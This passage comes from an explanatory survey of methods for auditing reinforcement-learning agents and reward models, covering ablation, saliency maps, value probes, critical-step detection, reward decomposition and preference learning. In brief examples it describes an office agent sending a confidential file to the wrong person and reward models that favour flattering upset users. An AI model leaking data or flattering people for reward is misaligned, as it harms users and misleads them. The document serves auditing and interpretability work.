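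But the features themselves mattered for behaviour. The researchers edited the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received the buzzsaw feature, and made a separate edit for enemies moving left. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Without the buzzsaw feature | Without the left-moving enemy feature |
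|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent ran into buzzsaws about 34 times as often, while its other failures hardly changed. The critic takes no part in choosing actions, so the extra collisions must have come through the actor. Attribution of the critic's output had found a feature that the actor also used, presumably because the two outputs share all but the final layer. If the actor and critic were separate networks, features found in the critic might not exist in the actor.

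The attribution didn't identify everything the agent used to avoid buzzsaws, though. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the feature increased these failures by only about two fifths as much, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

An auditor who is only interested in the actor can therefore still use the critic to find features worth testing. The edit showed that the actor relied on the buzzsaw feature, not the size of the feature's credit for the critic's output. In the cart example, the auditor would start with the deadline, which has the largest credit for the critic's output. Removing the deadline would not change the choice between driving on and waiting, so the auditor could test the person next.

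### Testing claims based on saliency maps

Such tests used to be rare. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents based on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

The researchers tested three such explanations themselves. They trained actor-critic agents on versions of two Atari games whose state they could change directly. Changing the state has an advantage over blurring pixels, which can produce pictures that the game would never show.

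Their first test concerned the tunnel in Breakout, which saliency maps often highlight. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. This counts against the idea that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel. But the researchers measured only the maps, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still have aimed at tunnels in some positions.

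The second game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers reset the score every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died earlier, and the drop was largest when the score jumped around. The agent's actions therefore depended on the score, although the unfamiliar images may have caused some of the drop. An auditor shouldn't dismiss a feature as irrelevant to behaviour just because, like a score, it seems useful only to the critic for judging how the game is going.

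The maps were a poor indicator of this damage. The score stayed about as salient as before under every change, and changes in salience correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

In the third test, the researchers checked whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, a pattern the researchers thought they had seen in the saliency maps. Across 1,000 frames, two of the five enemies showed a statistically significant correlation between distance and salience, but in opposite directions. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their salience. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but can't explain its behaviour on their own.

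More recently, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* took up this criticism. It adds up the saliency of each object's pixels, tracks the totals throughout training and tests them against behaviour. It compares A2C and PPO, which train an actor and a critic, with DQN and QR-DQN, which choose actions by their estimated values. In Breakout, attention first moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle for all four. Later, the bricks' share of the total rose back to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO.

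The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN sometimes lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO were largely unaffected. Changing the colour of the score and the wall above the bricks made little difference to any of the agents. The maps had therefore pointed to a weakness that the agents' normal scores didn't show.

One possible reason is that the remaining bricks help predict the return. If the new colour distorts those predictions, a value-based agent can choose the wrong action, whereas in A2C and PPO the same error could affect only the critic. But the experiment didn't test this, and the researchers attribute part of the difference to replay buffers, the stores of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn. The totals also don't separate the actor's saliency from the critic's, because the method traces saliency through the last hidden layer, which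 both share.

The same study found that attention to a worthless object can affect behaviour. In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the agents kept some attention on that ball. In trials where they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one.

### Value estimates inside language models

A language model trained without a critic may still contain information about how well it is likely to do. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the larger model's hidden activations. Choi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the expected reward on a prompt, meaning the average reward over many possible answers. They compared these probes with separately trained critics as large as the model, on four models of up to 120 billion parameters, with tasks in mathematics, coding,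 tool use and following instructions. The probes were about as accurate as the critics, and often more accurate, though the comparison was not quite even because the probes also received information from one of the model's answers. Still, an auditor could use such a probe to estimate V for a model that never had a critic.

The probe's success doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes an answer. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for causal evidence. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem, and found that fewer than 1% of a layer's activations, which they call value neurons, were enough for the prediction. When they set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers. Doing the same to randomly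 chosen neurons left it at 74.6%.

Removing value neurons in one of these layers also lowered accuracy on two other reasoning tests, but had little effect on two tests of factual recall. This is suggestive, but weaker evidence than the buzzsaw experiment, where removing one feature caused one matching kind of failure. Xu and colleagues warn that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. Setting such neurons to zero could disrupt the model's reasoning even if the model never uses an estimate of its own success.

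In *Represented but Not Used* (November 2026), Luo, Pan and colleagues tested directly whether a language-model agent's choices match the values that a probe can find in it. They used two environments. In Grid, the agent looks for a goal on a 5 × 5 map and sees only the adjacent squares at each step. The researchers scored each move by the length of the shortest remaining path on the map as the agent knew it so far. This score measures how promising a move is if the agent then takes the shortest route, so it isn't the same as Q for an agent that often walks in circles. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they estimated Q itself by letting the agent continue 40 times from each product it could click on.

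The probes usually identified the better action, even in many states where the agent chose a worse one. The table, calculated from the study's results, shows how often the probes and the agent were each right.

| Model | Grid: probe | Grid: policy | WebShop: probe | WebShop: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 41.4% | 84.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 62.3% | 82.3% | 55.2% |
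| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2% | 64.2% | 80.2% | 49.9% |

In Grid, the policy was wrong and the probe was right in 34% to 58% of states, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. The researchers call this value-policy dissociation. An auditor who used only the probe would conclude that the smallest model nearly always encodes the best move and might expect it to reach the goal, but it succeeded on only 12.6% of maps.

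It is harder to say whether the models had evaluated the moves. The researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, so it may have combined facts about the map in a way that the model never does. They did check that the Grid probe wasn't just counting the horizontal and vertical steps to the goal, since it also ranked the moves correctly when an obstacle forced a detour. But when they changed the hidden activations in the direction that the probe reads, the agent's preference between two actions shifted only slightly and inconsistently.

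The researchers had more success with a method called Natural Value Transport. It learns how the hidden activations change when the values of the actions change, for example when a square on the map is blocked instead of free, and adds this change to the activations. In the later layers, this shifted the margin between two actions more consistently. When they used the probe to pick an action and the new method to push the agent towards it, the smallest model's success rate on 100 Grid maps rose from 14% to 30%. On WebShop, the largest model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

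These gains show that the activations contain information that could improve the agent's choices, but not that the method works by changing an internal estimate of value. In Grid, the method learns from pairs of maps that differ in whether a square is blocked, so it may instead make the model act as if there were an obstacle in the way. The study covers only three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how large the gap is in the most capable agents.

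A probe of this kind can still help an auditor locate a fault. If an office agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person and the probe also ranks that action highest, the agent may have misjudged the consequences or lacked the information to foresee them. If the probe ranks refusing higher, the agent had the information but the policy didn't act on it, and giving the agent more of it may not help. The auditor would still have to explain the policy's output to find out why the agent sent the file.

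## When should the audit explain the final reward?

Explaining the policy's output can show why the office agent sent the file, but not how much that step contributed to what happened later. After an accident, an auditor usually has to work back from the result to the steps that led to it. These may not be the steps where the agent responded most strongly to its inputs.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the video game Pong. Just after hitting the ball, the agent can move its paddle at random for a few steps because the ball is moving toward the opponent. If the policy always follows the ball, an attribution of the action may give nearly all the credit to the ball's position, even though a different move would probably lead to the same score. When the ball comes back, one wrong move can lose the point.

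Conversely, a step that looks minor can determine the result. Suppose the warehouse cart chooses between two aisles with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. The logit margin is only 0.08, so nobody would pick this step for review. But if the chosen aisle leads to a loading bay where the cart gets stuck behind a forklift, that choice makes the delivery fail.

### Reward, expected return and harm

The cart's return of 4.58 in the first example comes from a single run and depends partly on luck. If someone had moved a forklift a minute earlier, the same decisions might have led to a higher return. The expected return of driving on, which averages over such luck, was 6. The run was worse than average, but this alone doesn't show that the cart made a mistake.

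Neither number includes a harm that the reward leaves out. If the cart brushes against someone on the way and still delivers on the fourth step, its return is 4.58, the same as if it had kept its distance. Q, V and A are averages of returns or differences between such averages, so they don't include the contact either, and no baseline or attribution method can fix this. If the contact delays the cart, the return falls, but only because of the delay.

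The auditor therefore has to measure the harm separately. Let H be 1 if the cart touches someone during a run and 0 otherwise. Repeated runs might show contact after 3% of decisions to drive on and 0.1% of decisions to wait. Q is higher for driving on (6 versus 5), even though driving on leads to contact thirty times as often. The auditor can explain the expected value of H with the same attribution methods as before.

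Explaining the final reward is useful when the reward measures what the auditor cares about and the auditor wants to know which decisions produced a result. SVERL's outcome explanations attribute the expected return to features of a single state, so an auditor investigating a whole episode first needs to find the steps that mattered.

### EDGE: predicting the reward from the episode

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues) trains a separate model to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions. This requires only records of past episodes, not the agent's policy or value network.

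A recurrent network processes the episode in order and produces a list of numbers, h, at each step, which summarises that step and those before it. A smaller network turns the last h into e, a summary of the whole episode.

Next, a Gaussian process gives each step a value, f_t. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and with the kernel used here, similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The kernel k measures the similarity:

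k(x, x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Θ (x − x′))

It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the learned matrix Θ. EDGE adds two kernels, so that the values of two steps have the covariance

α₁² k_step(h, h′) + α₂² k_episode(e, e′)

The first term links similar steps and the second links steps from similar episodes. Finally, a linear regression predicts the final reward y of an episode with T steps:

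y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

The weight w_t is the importance of step t and is the same for every episode, so w₄₀ measures how much the fortieth step matters in general. But an accident may happen at a different step in each episode. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues either look for steps that correlate strongly with the generally important ones or use a small network to set the weights for each episode.

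The weights also depend on the recorded episodes. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this limits how well EDGE can evaluate states that are not in those episodes. That could be a problem when auditing a rare accident.

To test the weights, Guo and colleagues change the agent's actions. They can't just replace one action in a recording, because the agent would then have met different states and acted differently. Instead, they replay the episode up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, make the agent act at random during those steps, and let its policy finish the game. If the run takes up a share p_l of the episode and the reward changes by a share p_d of the largest possible change, the score is

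log(p_l) − log(p_d)

Lower scores are better. If random actions during 5% of the episode change the reward by half the maximum, the score is log(0.05) − log(0.5) = −2.3. EDGE scored best in Pong and in two simulated contests, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend.

In another test, the researchers found the 30 steps that most often mattered in 2,000 games the agent had won, then forced it to act at random at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, its win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 points with the steps picked by the best of the four other methods. The difference was much smaller in You-Shall-Not-Pass (35 against 34) and Kick-And-Defend (43 against 41).

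Improving the agent was harder. The researchers replayed lost games with random actions at the important steps and saved the actions that led to a win. Using these actions in similar states raised the win rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points. They had more success with a runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass whose opponent tricked it into losing by deliberately falling over. In lost games, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps where the opponent fell. Hiding the opponent from the runner at those steps raised the runner's win rate by 35 percentage points.

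### StateMask: finding the steps that can be random

StateMask changes the agent's actions from the start instead of fitting a model to old episodes. At each step, a second network, the mask, either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. Cheng and colleagues train the mask to randomise a required share of the steps while keeping the agent's expected total reward as close as possible to the original. The method treats a step as important if the mask is likely to keep the agent's action there.

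Across ten games, the masked agent's expected reward differed from the original agent's by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most. The researchers then forced random actions at the 10% of steps that each method ranked as most important. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points. Two of the methods use the agent's value estimates. One picks the states with the highest V, and the other picks those with the largest gap between the best and the average Q.

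| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Highest V | Largest gap in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.9 | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.9 | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 |
| Connect 4 | −35.4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 |
| DouDizhu, a card game | −29.9 | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 |
| StarCraft II | −83.0 | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 |

In Pong, random actions in the states with the highest V did almost no damage. A state can have a high value because the agent is about to win whatever it does, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the agent's action there was important. The gap in Q was better at identifying important states, which makes sense because it measures how much the choice of action matters.

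StateMask did best in every game, but in StarCraft II the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE's result was a drop of 35 points in one paper and under 3 in the other. The tests weren't identical, but the gap shows how much such a result can depend on the setup. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which extends the idea to several agents, reports that random actions at critical steps lowered the reward by 15% in Pong and a driving game. EDGE was slightly ahead of StateMask there, with 13% against 12%.

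StateMask can miss steps whose effects cancel. If a random action would lower the final reward by 5 points at one step and raise it by 5 at another, the mask can randomise both without changing the total. Both steps then appear unimportant, although the agent chose well at the first and made a mistake at the second.

A simplified version makes this problem worse for an audit. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, assume that random actions are never better on average than the agent's own. The masked agent then can't outperform the original, so they train the mask to earn as much reward as possible, with a bonus α for each step it randomises:

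R′ = R + α · m, where m is 1 if the mask randomises the action and 0 otherwise

This trains faster, and its explanations did about as well in their tests. But if the agent makes a serious mistake in some state, a random action may well be better. Randomising that step then raises the masked agent's reward, so the mask marks the step as unimportant, although it may be the one the auditor is looking for. In the 2023 study, the original StateMask objective did better than directly maximising the masked agent's reward when the agents were poorly trained, which fits this concern.

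### Splitting the reward by type

Knowing which step mattered doesn't show what the agent gained or risked there. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into types, such as speed and collisions, and learn a separate action value for each. The total is

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a driverless car can change lanes or stay where it is.

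| Reward type | Change lanes | Stay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 | 14 | +6 |
| Collisions | −9 | −4 | −5 |
| Total Q | 11 | 10 | +1 |

If each collision subtracts 100 points and rewards aren't discounted, the −5 means that changing lanes raises the expected number of collisions by 0.05. An auditor who saw only the total difference of +1 would miss this, because the total would be the same if changing lanes gained one point for speed at no extra risk.

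Attributions of the parts also add up to the attribution of the total. A slow lorry ahead might get +4 for the speed difference, because changing lanes takes the car past it, and −4 for the collision difference, because the car has to pull out close behind it. The lorry's attribution for the total difference is then zero, even though it strongly affects both parts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) raises the question of which inputs matter most for a single type of reward.

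The list of differences gets long when there are many reward types. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, plus the fewest disadvantages needed to show why every advantage in that set is necessary. If changing lanes also scored +1 for comfort and −0.5 for fuel, the disadvantages would total 5.5. Speed alone would outweigh them, so the short explanation would list only speed and collisions. Because a short explanation can leave out a small entry for a serious harm, an auditor should check the full list.

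The separate values must describe the policy that the agent actually follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues update each Q_c towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where a⁺ is the action with the highest total Q in the next state s′. An earlier method, HRA, instead uses the action with the highest Q_c, as if the agent would act only for that type of reward from then on. For the car, the collision estimate would assume that it drives purely to avoid collisions after changing lanes, which could understate the risk. In a small grid game, HRA's agent kept walking into a wall next to a treasure because its estimates included gold that it never went to collect.

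In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the decomposition also showed that shaping rewards for speed and distance largely determined whether the agent fired its main engine near the landing pad. Surprisingly, the crash penalty hardly mattered. Potential-based shaping would cancel out of the difference between two actions' values, so a large shaping difference means that the rewards aren't potential-based or that the estimates are inaccurate.

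*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits the expected rewards by when they arrive, and can split expected events the same way. This would show whether the car's collision risk comes during the lane change or later. To cover a harm that the reward omits, an auditor could add contact with a person as another reward type and give it zero weight in the agent's total. The agent would act as before, but the auditor could see how much contact to expect after each action.

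### Luck, other actors and later decisions

One objection to explaining results is that they depend on luck and other people as well as the agent. Averaging reduces the effect of luck but can require many runs. If returns have a standard deviation of 5, measuring the difference between two actions with a standard error of 0.1 takes 5,000 independent runs of each. Random actions in the real world may also be too dangerous. Cheng and colleagues reply that developers who train agents for such settings usually need a simulator anyway. The test can be run there, but errors in the simulator can make its results wrong.

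The result also depends on what happens after the step. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, considers a state important if switching to a baseline policy from there on would greatly change the reward. EDGE's test instead gives control back to the agent. On an icy bend, a car might survive a few random steering movements nine times out of ten if its own policy then took over, but only half the time if a crude backup controller drove from the bend onwards. The bend would look minor in EDGE's test but decisive in Lee's. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent can recover should use EDGE's test, while Lee's suits an audit of a handover to a backup system.

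For a single incident, an auditor can separate an action's direct effect from the effect of later decisions. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. The AI recommends a treatment at each step, and the clinician can override it. In one case where treatment failed, the AI recommended mechanical ventilation at step 10 and the clinician agreed. The paper estimates an 82% probability that treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had instead given vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

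This estimate describes what would have happened to the same patient, with the same luck as far as the record reveals it. The effect can be divided into two parts. If the original treatment at step 10 is kept but all later decisions change to those the clinician and the AI would have made after vasopressors, the probability of success rises from 0 to 0.374. Changing the treatment at step 10 as well raises it by another 0.446. Later decisions therefore account for 45.6% of the effect, and the treatment's influence on the patient accounts for 54.4%.

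Shapley values then divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. If the clinician could not have predicted how the AI would respond, the researchers suggest assigning the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it. The causal calculation produces the percentage, but deciding what the clinician should have foreseen is a separate judgment.

In a second experiment, a language model gave instructions to two agents that carried objects. When the researchers made one agent pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but it got zero credit for the effect on the reward because only the agents could act on the environment. An auditor shouldn't conclude from the zero credit that the instructions had no influence.

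The method relies on assumptions about how chance works, because causal models that fit the same records can give different predictions of what would have happened. It also takes more computation as the number of agents and steps grows.

### Training records behind an action or a return

An auditor who has found a harmful decision may want to trace it to the agent's training. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, score the records from one round of PPO training with two different targets:

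f_action = log π(a | s)

f_return = average of log π(a | s) · Â(s, a)

Here Â is the estimated advantage, and the average covers the states and actions in that round. The raw return is not used because it is noisy and because the data changes with the policy. A record's score measures how well its training gradient lines up with the target's gradient.

A record's scores for the action and for the return can have opposite signs. Suppose the record raises the log-probability of an action by 0.1, and that action's advantage is −2. The record gets a positive score for the action, but this action contributes 0.1 · (−2) = −0.2 to the record's score for the return. Explaining the action suits an auditor who wants to know where a dangerous habit came from, while explaining the return helps identify what limited the agent's performance.

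In a driving task, Hu and colleagues used the action target to trace how an agent learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, regardless of traffic. Later, they came from similar situations, with a vehicle close ahead. With the return target, the most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the researchers compared these estimates with simulated runs and found that many had the wrong sign.

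The return target uses the same kind of estimates, so it could inherit their errors. Hu and colleagues reply that the errors matter less when averaged over many records. Their results support this, since agents trained with repeated filtering of harmful records matched standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds.

These scores cover only one round, but a record also affects which data the agent collects next. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) tracked the influence of records over several rounds. In Lunar Lander, some records that looked harmful within a round helped in the long run, and some that looked helpful did harm. Filtering records by their long-run influence reduced the number of runs needed to match standard training by 42.8% on average.

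Even so, the scores are weak evidence against any particular record. When Liu and colleagues retrained two simulated robots without certain groups of records, the predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of only 0.19 and 0.22. The one-round method did worse, at 0.06 and 0.14. An auditor who suspects that certain records caused a dangerous behavior should retrain the agent without them, several times if possible, and check whether the behavior disappears.

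## What does explaining a reward model show about the agent?

If a developer trained an agent on human preferences, an auditor can examine the reward model that scored the agent's responses during training. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) support this approach because an agent's goal may be simpler than its policy. For example, a passenger in a strange city may know that the car will reach the airport without being able to predict the driver's turns. They expect the difference in simplicity between goals and policies to grow as agents become more capable.

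The deployed agent usually doesn't compute the reward model's score. An explanation of the score describes the signal used to train the agent, but an auditor needs further evidence to show that the agent learned what the signal rewarded.

### What preference pairs determine

A language reward model learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, which most developers use, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

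P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function. A score difference of 0 means a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the recorded pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response.

Only differences between scores for the same prompt enter this formula. Any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone therefore cancels:

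[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

This is the shift invariance of softmax again, with responses in place of actions.

Take two hypothetical reward models for a chatbot. Let u be 1 if the user sounds upset, k be 1 if the response is correct and f be 1 if it flatters the user, and suppose that

r_A = 2k + f + 2uf

r_B = 2k + f + 2uf − 4u

For any given preference, both models give the same probability, so no amount of preference data could distinguish them. Attributions of a single score can still differ between them. The table shows Shapley values for a correct and flattering response to an upset user, measured from a baseline of zero. The second row compares this response with a correct but plain one.

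| Target | Credit for the upset user, model A | Credit for the upset user, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the flattering response | +1 | −3 |
| Score of the flattering response minus score of the plain one | +1 | +1 |

The difference between two responses' scores is more useful to an auditor than model B's score for a single response. Flattery adds 1 point for a calm user and 3 points for an upset one, so the predicted preference for the flattering response is 73% when the user is calm and 95% when the user is upset. An auditor who explained only the single score might report that the model penalises upset users, but the same penalty applies to every response, so it can't affect which one scores higher.

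The response's features get the same credits in both models (+2 each for being correct and for flattering), because c(x) doesn't depend on the response. This may not hold under conditional removal, which can credit a feature of the response for the effect of a prompt feature that often accompanies it.

Skalse and colleagues proved how much of a reward function unlimited comparisons could determine. In one of their settings, people compare complete runs, including runs with different starting states, and make mistakes exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The comparisons then determine every run's return up to one constant shared by all runs. People who rate a chatbot compare only responses to the same prompt, which leaves a separate unknown constant for each prompt. The comparisons also don't determine the reward for situations the agent could not reach in the training environment,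 which is a problem for predicting its behaviour elsewhere.

The size of the credits depends on how often people disagree. If 73% of people prefer one response, the score difference should be 1. If everyone prefers it, a larger difference always fits better, so the data show which response is better but not by how much.

### From the score to the policy

Developers usually train the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference policy, π_ref, which is the model as it was before this stage. For each prompt, they maximise

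E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of this penalty for moving away from the reference. (For the maximum-entropy agents discussed earlier, β had the opposite role.) *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the optimal policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula shows that the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π = π*. Taking logarithms gives

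β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so if the attribution keeps the prompt fixed, each word of the response gets the same credit for the left-hand side as for the reward. For an optimal policy, explaining this log-ratio therefore matches explaining the reward model. Credits for the prompt's words differ by their credits for β log Z(x), but this term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. Adding c(x) to the reward also adds c(x) to β log Z(x), so models A and B lead to the same optimal policy.

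*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same formula to avoid the need for a reward model. This method, DPO, trains the policy directly on preference pairs and treats β times the log-ratio as the reward. An auditor with access to both the policy and its reference can explain this implicit reward.

Even for an optimal policy, a credit for the reward doesn't show how often the agent will behave a certain way. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the flattering one scores 1 point more than the plain one. If the reference policy flatters 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the optimal policy flatters 65% of the time. If β is 0.1, it flatters more than 99.9% of the time. If the reference policy flatters once in a million responses and β is 0.5, the optimal policy flatters about seven times in a million, even though the credit for flattery is the same in all three cases.

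Real policies also depart from the formula. Training usually stops before the policy is optimal, and a policy learns only from responses it produces, so a high-scoring response it never produces has no effect. Developers often add further stages of training with other data or rewards. On unfamiliar prompts, the policy and the reward model can make different errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how well its policies generalise to such prompts compared with policies trained using a separate reward model.

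An auditor with access to the probabilities can check how closely a policy follows the formula. In the example, β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios should be 1. If the result is close to 0, the policy has hardly learned the reward model's preference for flattery.

### A faulty reward that trained a good policy

Michaud and colleagues found a case in which the reward model was plainly wrong but the policy was not. Their agent moved around a small grid and earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. They trained a network to predict this reward from pictures of the grid before and after each move. The correct calculation is to find the goal in the first picture and check whether the agent covers it in the second.

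A saliency map of the learned reward showed that it depended almost entirely on the second picture. The researchers suspected that the network gave a point whenever no goal was visible, and they tested this with handmade pictures. When they removed the goal, the reward was close to 1. When they added a second goal, an agent that reached one goal got a reward close to 0, since the other was still visible.

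They then trained policies in a grid with two goals. A policy trained on the faulty reward earned almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward. The faulty reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, which presumably still made a goal the best place to go. The researchers point out that this result was lucky, because if the grid contained an object that deleted every goal, the faulty reward would lead the agent to that object.

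Their experiments with Atari games gave a similar result. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended most on the score display, which changes as soon as the agent earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the learned reward depended on the ball. The researchers removed the display from both games and trained new policies with the old reward networks.

| Game | Score display | Return with the true reward | Return with the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
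|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |
| Breakout | Shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 259 | 90 | 35% |

Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, as the saliency map had suggested. But the policy trained on this noisy reward came closer to its counterpart than before. The map had correctly identified what the reward network used, but this was not enough to predict the effect on the policy. Michaud and colleagues explain that ordinary attribution methods treat all changes in the reward as equally important. Yet rescaling every reward does not change the best policy, while a small change that swaps the best and second-best states can alter the agent's behaviour.

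Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, respond to this problem by simplifying the reward before anyone explains it. They search the rewards that differ from the original only by potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy, and choose one that is mostly zero or varies smoothly. In a 10 × 10 grid, this turned a confusing pattern of shaped rewards back into something close to a single reward at the goal.

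The results were worse for rewards that a network had learned from preferences or demonstrations in the same grids. These rewards remained noisy after the simplification, which suggests they contained real errors. Jenner and Gleave also warn that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn. So two rewards with the same optimal policy may produce different agents in practice.

For a chatbot, an auditor can do something similar by scoring several responses to the same prompt and subtracting the average score from each, which removes c(x). If the responses come from the policy, each difference estimates that response's advantage.

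### Rewriting responses to test an explanation

Hiding single words often produces broken sentences, so researchers who study language reward models usually rewrite the whole response. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start with two responses, one of which the reward model prefers. They ask GPT-4o to make the preferred response worse, or the other one better, on each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, correctness or verbosity. They then check which rewrites reverse the preference.

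In one test, a user asked about the owner of a phone number. Two reward models with the same architecture both preferred the response that withheld private information. One reversed its preference after rewrites that changed the response's appropriateness, relevance, assertiveness, informativeness or sensitivity. The other reversed its preference only when the rewrites changed informativeness or sensitivity. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its preference, since it focused on harmful and sensitive content. The models' training supports this interpretation, because only the second was trained on data about harmlessness.

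The method also uncovered a fault in the second model. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the model scored a refusal higher after a rewrite made it disrespectful to the user. Larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters, had similar problems. These findings apply only to the reward models, because the study didn't train any policies with them.

Rewrites can also change things that nobody asked to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how this distorts the results. They tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably doesn't, and added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by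 2 points.

The remedy is to rewrite the review a second time, back to its original property. The second rewrite starts with a vowel again but keeps the corrected spelling, and it also scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is 0, the expected answer. For a response y that has the property, the estimated effect is

r(x, second rewrite with the property restored) − r(x, first rewrite without it)

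Reber and colleagues average this difference over many responses, together with the matching difference for responses that lack the property. They prove the average is correct if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the score. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate drifted away from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

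This correction matters for length bias, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes as a tendency to score long responses highly regardless of how helpful they are. A simple comparison of the average scores of long and short responses may reflect other qualities that long responses tend to have. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with double rewriting and suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

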